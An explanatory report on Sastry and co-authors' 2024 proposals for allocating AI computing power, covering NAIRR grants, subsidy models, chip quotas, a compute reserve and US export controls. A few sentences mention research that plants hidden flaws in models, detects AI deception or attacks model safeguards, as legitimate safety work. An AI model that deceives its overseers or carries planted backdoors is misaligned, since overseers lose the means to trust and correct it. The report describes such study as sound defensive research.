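# Allocating computing power to steer AI: the proposals of Girish Sastry and co-authors

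## What the report means by allocating compute

Compute governance is the use of computing power as a tool of AI policy. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, so whoever decides where the chips go has some influence over which models developers can build. Governments already use this influence when they subsidize chip factories, restrict chip exports or buy supercomputers for their researchers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published on February 14, 2024, Sastry, Heim and seventeen colleagues explain how such steps work and how much further they could go. They define allocation, one part of compute governance, as "the ability to influence which AI systems are built, when, and by whom".

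Girish Sastry, the first author, worked at the time on the policy research team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, has since listed him as an independent researcher. His co-authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, a research nonprofit), three institutes at the University of Cambridge, and other universities and research groups. They include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the economist Diane Coyle. Five of the nineteen authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and OpenAI has an interest in who else gets compute. Four of the co-authors, including Heim and Anderljung, addressed this in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for GovAI, where they called suspicion of a bias toward AI developers "healthy".

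The report describes twelve policy mechanisms as illustrations, and its authors disagree about which of them, if any, would be desirable. According to a note on the title page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, or endorsement by anyone's employer. The public remarks of one author, Haydn Belfield, also vary a good deal in tone. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), he said that ungoverned compute "poses severe risks to society". Six weeks later, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) wrote in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that "some things are better ungoverned".

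The report uses "policymaker" unusually broadly, to cover lawmakers, national security officials, standard-setting bodies, coalitions of governments and decision-makers at AI companies. A cloud company that gives a university free computing time is therefore allocating compute, just as a ministry would be. The drawback of this broad definition is that several of the report's recommended safeguards, such as judicial review and inspectors general, suit a government agency and would not apply to a company's grants office.

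Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, and the term also covers the hardware that supplies it. An AI chip is a high-end data-center chip made for AI work, unlike the chip in a games console. Researchers count training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a floating-point number, which is roughly a number with a decimal point.

The training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, illustrates how these units relate. Sastry and colleagues use outside researchers' estimate that it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100, Nvidia's top AI chip of that period, can perform 990 trillion FLOP per second, and they assume that a real training run achieves 30 percent of that. At that rate, the training would take about 19 million chip-hours, or 39 days on 20,000 chips. At their assumed rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour, it would cost about $105 million.

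### Why compute can be rationed

The case for allocation rests on four properties of compute. Large amounts of it are detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the building that houses it can cover several football fields. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory. Its supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, Nvidia designs over 90 percent of data center graphics processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines TSMC depends on.

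Sastry and co-authors rate no input to AI other than compute high on all four properties. They rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability, and human talent low on quantifiability. AI chips made up only about 1 in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so a rule can target them without affecting ordinary computers.

Suppose a science ministry owns 1,000 AI chips and has also paid for a new training algorithm. If it lends the chips to a climate group for March, nobody else can use them that month. In April, the ministry can lend them to a hospital or switch them off. If it publishes the algorithm, thousands of people may download it on the first day. Every copy works as well as the original, and people will still have their copies after the ministry takes down the web page. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption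 algorithm, in the 1970s.

A finished AI model, like an algorithm, is much easier to copy than a chip. Once a developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy them, and running one copy takes far less compute than training did. Allocating compute therefore has most of its effect before and during training.

The properties also weaken with time. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, and better chips make that compute cheaper. Sastry and colleagues accept this but argue that, as long as more compute keeps producing more ability, the strongest models will come from a few developers with enormous clusters. That answer is reasonable, but it supports a narrower claim. Allocation can affect who gets a capability first and how long everyone else waits for it, but it probably can't stop the capability from eventually spreading.

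Later papers question how far the four properties can support policy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that policy instruments that rely on compute tend to assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. That criticism applies most to schemes that depend on knowing what a chip is computing. Giving out hours on a government's own machine needs no new technology. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects on political grounds that the argument from concentration "cuts two ways", since a cloud provider that could help a community share compute fairly could equally help a state or a company restrict access to it.

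### Three uses of compute and four aims for allocation

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for compute: allocation, visibility and enforcement. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, for example by requiring cloud providers to report their largest customers. Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule, perhaps one day through chips that block forbidden workloads. The three overlap in practice. A regulator that cuts off a rule-breaker's supply of chips is using allocation to enforce the rule, and a funder needs some visibility to check whether the computing time it provided was used as intended.

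Allocation has four aims:

- favoring beneficial AI, for instance by giving machine time to research on health, climate or safety through a program such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR);
- redistributing access within and between countries, which includes making compute harder for some countries to get, as export controls do;
- changing the overall pace of AI progress, with a legal quota on chip production or a public reserve that buys up chips and releases them at a chosen rate;
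- building a joint international project, which people often call a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory.

These measures require very different amounts of authority. Anyone with money can give machine time away, whereas a quota or an export control needs the force of law. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Belfield works, describes allocation entirely in terms of grants and publicly owned data centers, which are among the gentler measures. People who say they are for or against "allocating compute" may therefore have different measures in mind.

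### Compute or cash

A funder that wants to help a research group could send money, and many economists would advise it to. *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2008) surveys the long debate over whether governments should give people money or goods. The basic argument for money is that recipients can buy the goods if they want them and something else if they don't, so at equal cost they are never worse off with cash and are often better off.

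A numerical example from their survey also applies to compute. Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 100 and always splits its spending evenly between compute and everything else, mostly staff. Without a grant, it buys 50 of compute. With a cash grant of 125, its budget is 225, and it spends 112.5 on each. If the grant is 125 of compute instead, the lab uses all of it and spends its own 100 on everything else. Its compute rises by only 75, because it stops buying its own, and it ends up with only 12.5 more compute than it would have bought with the cash grant. With a grant of 100 or less, cash and compute would have had the same effect, because the lab would have topped up donated compute with its own money until it reached an even split. A funder who hopes to steer research with compute has to give a lot of it relative to what the recipient already spends.

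All of this assumes that recipients cannot resell what they get. If they can, the gift is effectively cash, as Currie and Gahvari note. Time on a public cluster is fairly hard to resell because the operator can see which accounts use it, while physical chips are easier to resell.

Some evidence also suggests that compute is not what researchers most lack. In *Resource Democratization*, Musser, Dunham and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers and found more concern about talent and data than about access to compute. In an earlier survey of more than 400 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), respondents said they would prioritize talent over compute if they had extra funding. Both studies come from CSET, so they provide little independent confirmation of each other. They may also understate the shortage of compute, because researchers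 who know they can't run a large experiment tend to plan smaller ones and then truthfully report that compute isn't the obstacle. Still, the findings support giving the typical academic group flexible funding.

In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that many economists favor cash, and say that the four properties make compute easier to allocate than data or algorithms. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, which compares compute with money.

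One better reply is that the funder may care what the recipient does. Markets undersupply public goods, and a funder who wants more safety experiments has no reason to be satisfied if the lab spends the grant on something it prefers. Currie and Gahvari concluded that such motives are the leading explanation for why governments give goods rather than cash.

Scarcity is another reason to grant compute instead of money. According to the report, in early 2024 even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders of compute, and academic and nonprofit projects often lost out to richer bidders. Money is little use to a project that can't get compute soon enough. Similarly, in a discussion of food aid, Gentilini (2023), in Brookings' *Why does in-kind assistance persist when evidence favors cash transfers*, imagined a recipient who generally prefers cash but may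 want food when prices are soaring. But IGC's *In-kind transfers as insurance*, a study of India, found that when prices vary, the best policy is cash that rises and falls with them; goods become attractive because governments cannot observe local prices in real time. Cloud companies publish their hourly rates, so a funder could adjust a cash grant for compute without much trouble. The scarcity argument for granting machine time therefore rests on the queues, which will come and go with the market.

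Allocating compute also includes withholding it, and a country that wants to keep chips from a rival cannot do that by handing out money.

### Knowing in advance who will do good

"Allocation is a blunt tool for public policy," Sastry and colleagues write, and this is true of both giving compute and withholding it. Allocating well requires knowing beforehand which people or projects are likely to do good or harm, and being able to direct compute accordingly. Most users do a mixture of things. A biology group that asks for machine time to model proteins may produce a vaccine, or a tool that also helps someone design a pathogen, and its request will look the same in both cases. Monitoring the chips doesn't show which the work will lead to, because a chip receives only very low-level instructions. If a government refuses people compute, they can also smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

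Sastry and his co-authors first propose combining allocation with enforcement, so that a regulator can act on what users do. For now that mostly means contracts, audits and penalties, since they call enforcement through chips "highly speculative". They also want to limit controls on compute to preventing catastrophes and threats to national security, where acting in advance is justified because the harm would be so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards. For lesser harms they would rely on fines, taxes and other remedies after the fact.

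That answer covers controls but not how a funder should choose whom to help. Research councils already face this problem, since they all fund proposals without knowing which will succeed, and a bad choice usually wastes some machine time. Occasionally it does more harm. Sastry and colleagues point out that poorly supervised science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields, so they would put subsidized users under oversight as well.

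Withholding compute by mistake harms people who have done nothing wrong, which is one reason Sastry and co-authors want to exempt small-scale computing altogether. But the exemption could also cover dangerous models. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A limit high enough to spare ordinary researchers would miss a dangerous model of that size, and lowering the limit to include it would also restrict many harmless models.

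## Giving compute to safety and public-interest research

The least coercive way to allocate compute is to give it to people whose work benefits the public but earns too little to pay for chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that the market underfunds this work. Companies will build many useful AI products without a subsidy, but they can't charge for most of the value of a better climate model or a test that catches dangerous behavior in a chatbot, because people benefit from these whether or not they pay. AI companies also outbid many of the universities and charities that would do such work when they compete for compute.

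The gap between academic and industry compute also tends to widen. According to Sastry and his co-authors, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles only every two to two and a half years. After two years, a university lab with a fixed budget could therefore run experiments about twice as large, but leading training runs would have grown sixteenfold, so the lab would have fallen behind by a factor of about eight. This is one reason many computer science professors have taken jobs in industry, which leaves fewer to train doctoral students or check AI companies' claims about their own models.

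A funder could give more compute to academics and nonprofits in general. Sastry and colleagues call such efforts laudable but think that supporting particular technologies may do more good.

### Building defenses first

Targeted support is based on differential technological development, a principle that Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set out in 2022. It means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. A funder who follows it cares about the order in which technologies arrive, and might support a method for detecting deception in AI models, software that repairs security holes before attackers find them, or a safer substitute for a risky technology.

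Sastry and co-authors want the most powerful machines to work early on defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats, because AI capabilities spread as the cost of developing them falls. Suppose that training a model that can find serious software flaws takes 10²⁶ FLOP this year, and that better algorithms halve the requirement every year. After seven years, the same ability takes less than 10²⁴ FLOP, chips cost less, and far more organizations can afford to train such a model. A government couldn't supervise them all without intruding on a great deal of ordinary computing. Sastry and co-authors call the hardware used for such training "ungovernable" compute. For the first few years, though, only the owners of the largest clusters have the ability. If they use that time to find and repair flaws, those who gain the ability later will have fewer to exploit.

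Sastry and co-authors also suggest that a government could help spread defensive technologies by subsidizing the compute needed to run them, or by requiring developers who used subsidized compute to open-source technologies that favor defense over attack.

The main weakness is that defensive technology can be hard to tell from offensive technology. Software that finds security holes is useful to whoever runs it first, and so is a model that predicts which mutations would let a virus escape a vaccine. Publishing either one helps defenders only if they can act on it faster than attackers can, and a hospital with two IT staff may take months to install a patch. Subsidizing the compute to run defensive systems seems the safer of the two proposals, because the operator can still choose who uses them and revoke access. An open-source release can't be undone, so someone has to judge correctly beforehand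 that the technology favors defenders.

### Cloud credits or public machines

A funder can give researchers credits for commercial clouds or buy machines of its own. Credits are quick to provide because the data centers and their support staff already exist. But they bring more business to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate the cloud market outside China, and they can make countries other than the United States more dependent on foreign companies. A public machine takes longer to set up, and the government then decides who uses it. Britain's AI Research Resource and the European Union's EuroHPC provide public machines.

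NAIRR, the US program, uses both methods. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and private partners. Donated credits have not always been available. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a presentation for applicants, listed Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's cloud service as "on pause" in January 2026, while Microsoft, IBM and the smaller company Voltage Park were still available. The organizers had warned in 2024 that they might remove resources once projects had taken up what the donors offered, and this may be what happened.

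The list of public machines still included 472 V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. It also included 1,360 H100-class chips at five computing centers, which NAIRR's users share with other researchers. All 1,360 working together would take about 19 months to repeat GPT-4's training, at the efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume.

Safety researchers have another reason to prefer public computers. The committee that matches approved NAIRR projects to resources includes a representative from every provider, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both providers. A team that plans to test one of those companies' safety claims may not want the company to see its proposal first. Applicants can ask to stay hidden from private partners, but only if they request government-funded resources alone. They would then give up the donated access to commercial models that they most need for some tests.

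### Which topics NAIRR supports

In the NAIRR Pilot's first call, NSF and its partners focused on safety, with examples such as testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and protecting them against adversarial attacks. The second call, which the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* reproduces, opened in May 2024 with a much longer list of subjects. By January 2026, the list that Dahan and colleagues showed to applicants no longer contained the word "safety".

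| Call | Place of safety among the topics | Project length |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Main theme: "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI"; health, environment and education come second | 6 months |
| May 2024 | One of 13 focus areas: "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" | 12 months |
| January 2026 | Part of one of 6 focus areas: "AI interpretability, security and trust" | Up to 12 months |

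The largest step in this shift came eight months before the change of president in January 2025, under the administration that had made safety the theme. A program that needs support from many agencies, universities and companies has good reasons to cover more subjects. A safety team could still apply under any of the three calls, but it now competes with projects in manufacturing and simulation on more equal terms.

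The first awards were varied. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) reports 27 projects on NSF-funded systems and eight on the department's own. Some studied the safety and security of language models or ways to protect privacy. Others mapped damage to permafrost from satellite images or identified agricultural pests. The topics the department highlighted included deepfake detection. Research teams also need money for salaries to make much use of computing time, and a year later NSF began a mass termination of grants. Some of the canceled grants concerned deepfake detection, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026).

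It is unclear how much of NAIRR's compute has gone to safety, because NSF's running totals count projects without sorting them by topic. The nearest figure is for ordinary research grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* randomly sampled 100 abstracts a year from grants that NSF's computing directorate made between 2018 and 2022, removed those that were not about AI, and sorted the rest by hand. It estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the AI money went mainly to "trustworthy AI", defined as interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy. Robustness, which included safety, received about 6 percent. Counting projects with even a partial focus on trustworthiness raised the total to roughly 18 percent.

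The analysts warned that their sorting relied on individual judgment. Grants from before 2023 are also weak evidence about computing time in 2026. But NAIRR publishes an abstract for every project, so anyone could sort its projects the same way. The analysts counted university computing clusters as spending on AI capabilities because a cluster open to everyone speeds up AI research of every kind, which bears on the choice between broad and targeted support.

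### Who can apply, and who checks the work

NAIRR is open to researchers and educators at US institutions, including nonprofits, government bodies and some small companies. Applicants write a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers judge it. They consider its fit with the focus areas, the feasibility of its method, the soundness of its compute estimate, and the team's experience, readiness to start and need for the resources. Under the May 2024 call, a team that applied by the 15th of a month would have a decision by the end of that month. Reviewers still meet about monthly, but by January 2026 applicants could wait up to three months for a decision, then another one to three weeks for access.

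These rules favor established groups. The May 2024 call excluded anyone applying from a personal email address, which shut out independent researchers. A team that has never run a large job will also struggle to show experience. NAIRR has since added start-up projects of up to three months so that newcomers can test their code and work out what resources to request. It decides on these applications within two weeks.

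Oversight after the award is light. Under the first call, teams submitted two paragraphs after one month, two more after three months, and a three-page final report. None of the review criteria concerns misuse of the results, although Sastry and colleagues want subsidized research to be governed in the same way as other AI development. NAIRR also requires teams to make their results public, which suits most public-interest science and lets other people check the work. The rule works much less well for a team that has found a reliable way to break a model's safeguards, because the team may need to tell the developer first and publish later. A sensible addition would be a short misuse review for projects in biology and cybersecurity, with permission to delay or withhold some details.

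### What the new operations center pays for

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and NSF is now turning it into a permanent program. The pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, according to NSF's announcement of an operations center to run NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

The center's $35 million covers five years, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) had offered one award of up to that amount for up to five years. The award averages $7 million a year, which would rent about 143 H100s around the clock at the price Sastry and colleagues used. But the center may not spend any of the money on machines for researchers. It will run the web portal, train users and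 coordinate the providers, and NSF will review its performance after two years. NAIRR's capacity will still depend on what federal agencies pay for and what companies donate.

The program's name has also changed. Hoke (2026), in *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, expands NAIRR as the National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing. The change probably follows from a presidential order for federal agencies to rename AI "super intelligence", which Dinner (2026) describes at NASA in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*.

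### What a typical large award can do

An award from another public program shows what this kind of support can achieve. NERSC, a Department of Energy computing center in California, offered projects in its 2026 call up to 10,000 node-hours on its Perlmutter supercomputer. Each node has four A100s, the generation of Nvidia chip before the H100. An A100 can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, and a well-run job might achieve 40 percent of that:

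- 10,000 node-hours × 4 chips = 40,000 chip-hours, or 1.44 × 10⁸ chip-seconds
- 1.44 × 10⁸ × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10²² FLOP

This is about 1,100 times less than the estimate for GPT-4 and 5,500 times less than a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs to the government once they reached that size.

A safety team can still do a lot with the award. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per model parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. The award could therefore train one model with 12 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, or fine-tune an existing model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens more than 400 times. That is enough to plant hidden flaws in models and test whether a detection method finds them, to study the internal workings of openly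 released models, or to try many kinds of attack on their safeguards.

It rules out training anything close to a leading model. The team couldn't change such a model's training data and retrain it to see whether a dangerous tendency disappears, or test a safety method throughout a full-scale run. Using a model that someone else has released takes less compute, but the team then has to study a finished model whose training it didn't control. More compute wouldn't let researchers look inside closed models, which requires the company's permission. NAIRR's credits from OpenAI and Anthropic only let researchers send questions to a model and read its answers.

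Awards of this size therefore fit the first argument for public compute, that markets neglect public goods, much better than the one about differential technological development. Sastry and colleagues want defenders to have a head start, but that is possible only on the largest clusters, most of which AI companies own. A pure safety project also might not qualify for NERSC's call, which was for AI in science and had criteria that include relevance to the Department of Energy's missions.

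The same award is large for a biology project. The 2023 order set a much lower reporting threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and fewer than six awards of this size combined would reach it. A funder that bases oversight on the amount of compute alone would probably give biology projects too little scrutiny.

### Are skilled people the real shortage?

Sastry and colleagues note that extra compute achieves little if nobody in the group knows how to use it, and they cite the earlier of the two CSET surveys in which respondents put talent ahead of compute. Both surveys are at least two years old and covered AI research in general. A safety group that trains its own models may need more compute than the average respondent.

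Newer evidence points to a shortage of machines as well. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, a 2026 study commissioned by NSF, found that the number of researchers who rely on shared computing and the cost of hardware are both rising rapidly, and that public investment isn't keeping up. NAIRR reached more than 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months, and 14 months later the number of research projects alone had passed 800. These figures show that many people want compute, but give little indication of how well they use it.

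A lack of skills holds back even strong groups. Rommie Amaro, a molecular biologist at UC San Diego whose laboratory models proteins on computers, told Hoke that there had been a gap between cutting-edge AI and what her field could do. Her team was taking video lessons from the staff of a new national data platform. NERSC's staff will advise on running code efficiently, but generally not on developing a model, so its awards are most useful to groups that already have an experienced engineer.

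Some of the compute can be used to train those engineers. Dahan and colleagues give the example of a university course in which 150 students each use a large chip for ten hours a week over two weeks, for a total of 3,000 chip-hours. The 40,000 chip-hours of one NERSC award would be enough for 13 such courses. In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million program of state and regional computing hubs that also combines access to machines with training.

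An allocator can learn from its own records whether it is shorter of chips or of people. It needs more chips if reviewers approve more good proposals than its machines can serve, and more people if approved teams leave many of their hours unused. The answer may also differ between applicants. A safety group of three with no engineer, if granted 40,000 chip-hours, would probably benefit most from also getting the salary for a fourth person who has trained models before.

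## Changing what AI developers pay and can buy

Grants of computing time go to researchers, but companies carry out the largest training runs, mostly on compute they own or rent in bulk. A government can influence those runs by changing what companies pay for compute, how many chips reach the market, or who may buy them. Subsidies are the mildest of these measures. Sastry and colleagues suggest that subsidies may encourage safe development, citing *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which presents a mathematical model of competing developers. In that model, subsidies encourage safe development only under certain conditions, and in some cases they make a disaster more likely.

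### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

The safety tax is how much more it costs to make a safe AI system than an equally capable unsafe one. If an unsafe model costs $100 million to train and its safe equivalent costs $120 million, the tax is $20 million. A developer that pays it has less left to spend on performance, and may lose to a rival that doesn't.

In the model, developers race for a single prize. Each buys compute and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs), which produce:

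- performance: p = B·Xp^β
- safety odds: s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive a developer is at each task, and α and β measure how fast the results grow with compute. Safety odds of 9 mean that a safe outcome is nine times as likely as a disaster, a 90 percent chance. The parameter θ sets the safety tax. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. It can also be zero or negative, for instance if customers refuse to buy self-driving cars that aren't safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance, and a disaster harms every developer, including those that didn't cause it.

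Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that a developer with safety odds of 9 responds to a subsidy by quadrupling both its safety compute and its performance compute. The extra safety compute doubles the odds. But performance doubles too, which divides the odds by 2^θ:

- if θ = 1.5, the new odds are 9 × 2 ÷ 2^1.5 ≈ 6.4, or about 86 percent
- if θ = 0.5, the new odds are 9 × 2 ÷ 2^0.5 ≈ 12.7, or about 93 percent

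The same subsidy therefore raises the chance of a disaster from 10 to 14 percent in the first case and lowers it to 7 percent in the second. This calculation holds the split between safety and performance fixed. In the full model, developers also change the split when prices change, and they react to each other.

Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical developers, a higher price of compute raises safety if and only if θ exceeds α/β, which is 1 in the example. (The paper's introduction states the condition differently, but this version fits the equations.) A discount for everyone therefore improves safety only if θ is below that value, and reduces it if θ is above. A government would need to know which case applies to AI development, and there is little evidence. The paper cites a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve with size at similar rates, which would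 favor cheaper compute. But that finding concerns much weaker chatbots, and harmlessness in a chatbot is only a small part of what safety means for a system that could cause a disaster.

### Choosing which developer to subsidize

A government could instead lower the price for a single developer. If the discount is large enough, the probability of a safe outcome in the model approaches 100 percent, because rivals can barely compete and the favored developer can shift its attention from performance to safety. A smaller discount often makes a safe outcome less likely, because rivals are still in the race and the favored developer puts much of its gain into performance.

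The result for very large subsidies assumes a fixed prize. Real AI companies can earn more from a better model even when no competitor is close behind, so a company with nearly free compute might keep using it to improve performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their claim would then no longer strictly hold. The policy would also mean choosing a company to dominate AI and paying for its dominance, which is hard to justify when changing one assumption can weaken the result.

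Subsidizing the more careful developer can increase the risk of a disaster. Suppose one company expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival does, and a government halves the careful company's compute price. The rival falls behind and cuts its safety spending to catch up, and the careful company may be unable to make up for the added risk. Under many of the values that Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidizing the less careful company was safer, because its lead reduced the pressure on it to neglect safety and the careful company didn't sacrifice much safety to keep up.

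They also tried defining carefulness as a belief that safety is hard to achieve. Under that definition, subsidizing the careful company is reliably the better choice if the companies' beliefs differ enough and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When their beliefs are closer, subsidizing the careful company can again be the worse choice.

When one developer is better at turning compute into performance and θ is moderately high, subsidizing that developer works best, because a wider gap between developers puts less pressure on the leader. At still higher values of θ, giving no subsidy is better than giving a modest one.

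Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically rather than proving them. They chose a finite set of parameter values, had a computer repeatedly find each developer's best response to the others until no developer wanted to change, and accepted a claim if it held at every point they tested. A claim could still fail at values between or beyond those points. The model also has only one input and one round, and every developer knows the others' circumstances. The model is useful mainly for showing how a plausible subsidy can backfire.

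A subsidy with conditions attached may work better, and Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which developers commit to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute. Such a contract would have to set a minimum for the company's total safety work, including work done on unsubsidized chips. Otherwise the company could move its existing safety tests to the subsidized chips and use its own chips to improve performance, just as the laboratory in the earlier example stopped buying compute when it received some free. Auditors would need access to check that the company meets the minimum.

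Subsidies may also have economic aims. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a company that owns a large AI model and two firms that pay to adapt it for their own products, such as legal assistants. In the model, compute subsidies were effective at helping consumers only when the costs of compute and data preparation were relatively low. When those costs were high, stronger price competition between the two firms worked better. Yet firms are most likely to ask for help with compute when it is expensive. Policies that made the firms compete on quality helped consumers at every level of cost. The model leaves out disasters, so it doesn't show whether a subsidy that helps consumers also raises the risks that Jensen and colleagues studied.

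### Limiting how many chips reach the market

Sastry and colleagues describe three reasons some people want to slow AI development as a whole: developers may be unable to protect dangerous models from theft, safety research may be falling behind, and society may need time to adapt. They also warn that the benefits lost to delay could be extremely large, and that a company or country that slows down alone may be overtaken.

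The simplest method they describe is a compute quota, a legal limit on how many AI chips manufacturers produce each year. It would slow the growth in computing power without stopping it. If developers own 10 million chips and the quota allows another 5 million a year, the total grows by 50 percent in the first year, 33 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third, assuming that no chips wear out. The law would probably have to limit total processing power, because a limit on the number of chips would encourage manufacturers to make each one faster.

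A quota would raise the price of compute for everyone, and those who already struggle to afford it would suffer most. It wouldn't let a government choose who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out. In Jensen's model, its effect on safety would be as uncertain as that of any other general price increase.

Sastry and colleagues doubt that chipmakers would welcome a quota, although producers in other industries sometimes welcome limits that raise prices. They reason that so few companies make AI chips that these companies can already set high prices, and a further cut in output would probably reduce their profits. Chipmakers would then have reason to lobby against the quota for as long as it lasted. They would also build fewer factories. A new factory takes years and billions of dollars to build, so a government that lifted the quota would still wait years for more chips.

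A compute reserve would avoid some of these problems. A public body, run by one government or several, would buy most or all leading AI chips at market prices and decide when to sell them or rent them out. Sastry and colleagues suggest it might review the evidence every six months. In their example, the reserve concludes that AI is moving somewhat too fast, so it supplies half of each order from the past six months and holds the rest for at least another six months.

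Suppose customers have ordered 1 million chips and the reserve holds 500,000. If chips keep improving at the rate given earlier, the held chips would lose about 13 to 16 percent of their value relative to new ones in six months. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the reserve would spend $15 billion and lose around $2 billion. The lost computing time matters more, because 500,000 H100s could provide 2.2 billion chip-hours in those six months, enough to repeat GPT-4's training more than 100 times. The reserve could recover some of this by renting the chips out for graphics or low-risk AI, provided it could check that renters weren't using them for anything else.

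Holding back 50 percent of new chips would also reduce developers' supply by less than 50 percent over time. If orders stay at 1 million chips every six months and the reserve always holds half for six months, developers receive 500,000 in the first period and 1 million in every later one, so they stay 500,000 behind. To keep slowing AI down, the reserve would have to hold more chips or hold them longer, which would cost more.

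A government that pays for a reserve can reverse the policy later. Chipmakers are paid for everything they produce, so they keep building factories, and the government can release the stored chips if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared. A quota has neither advantage. Like a quota, a reserve would probably push up prices, because the government would be a huge new buyer, but it might be able to negotiate them down.

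The more serious objection is that the reserve would concentrate power. A small group of officials would decide twice a year how much compute every AI company received, and each company would have billions of dollars at stake and therefore a strong incentive to influence them. Sastry and colleagues compare the reserve with central banks and with the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve. But anyone can judge a central bank against published inflation figures, and there is no comparable measure of whether AI is moving too fast. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the reserve could announce safety measures for developers and governments to meet before the next release. That would limit its discretion somewhat, though someone would still have to choose the measures and decide whether developers had met them.

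The reserve is a better way to slow AI than the quota, because its operators can correct a mistake. That flexibility also makes it easier to abuse, so fixed criteria and outside review would matter more for a reserve. Sastry and colleagues leave open whether anyone should have such power.

### Refusing particular buyers

Export controls let a government block chip sales to some buyers but not others. The United States has used them against China since October 2022, when it banned sales of the chips most relevant to AI. It has since both tightened and loosened the controls.

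In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, relaxed its rules for selling China chips at or below the level of Nvidia's H200. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the Bureau considers license applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. An exporter must show, among other things, that the sale won't delay American orders, and a US laboratory must test each shipment. Sales of a product to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what US customers receive.

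Chinese companies that couldn't buy American chips had been able to rent them in foreign data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that the exporter knows will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, because the Bureau considers these countries likely routes for diversion. Shipments there to US-based companies are exempt if the exporter reports them.

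"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the efficiency assumed earlier, they would take nearly three years to repeat GPT-4's training.

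The threshold applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites without the data centers needing a license under this provision. Those chips would be enough for many small experiments or for serving chatbot users, but poorly suited to training one very large model.

#### The case for denial and its costs

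The Bureau argues that large amounts of compute can be used to train and run models that help develop conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, or that aid cyber-espionage and disinformation. Denying buyers the compute takes effect before any of this happens. It also doesn't depend on the buyer keeping a promise, which helps when a government can't inspect what a foreign developer does with its chips.

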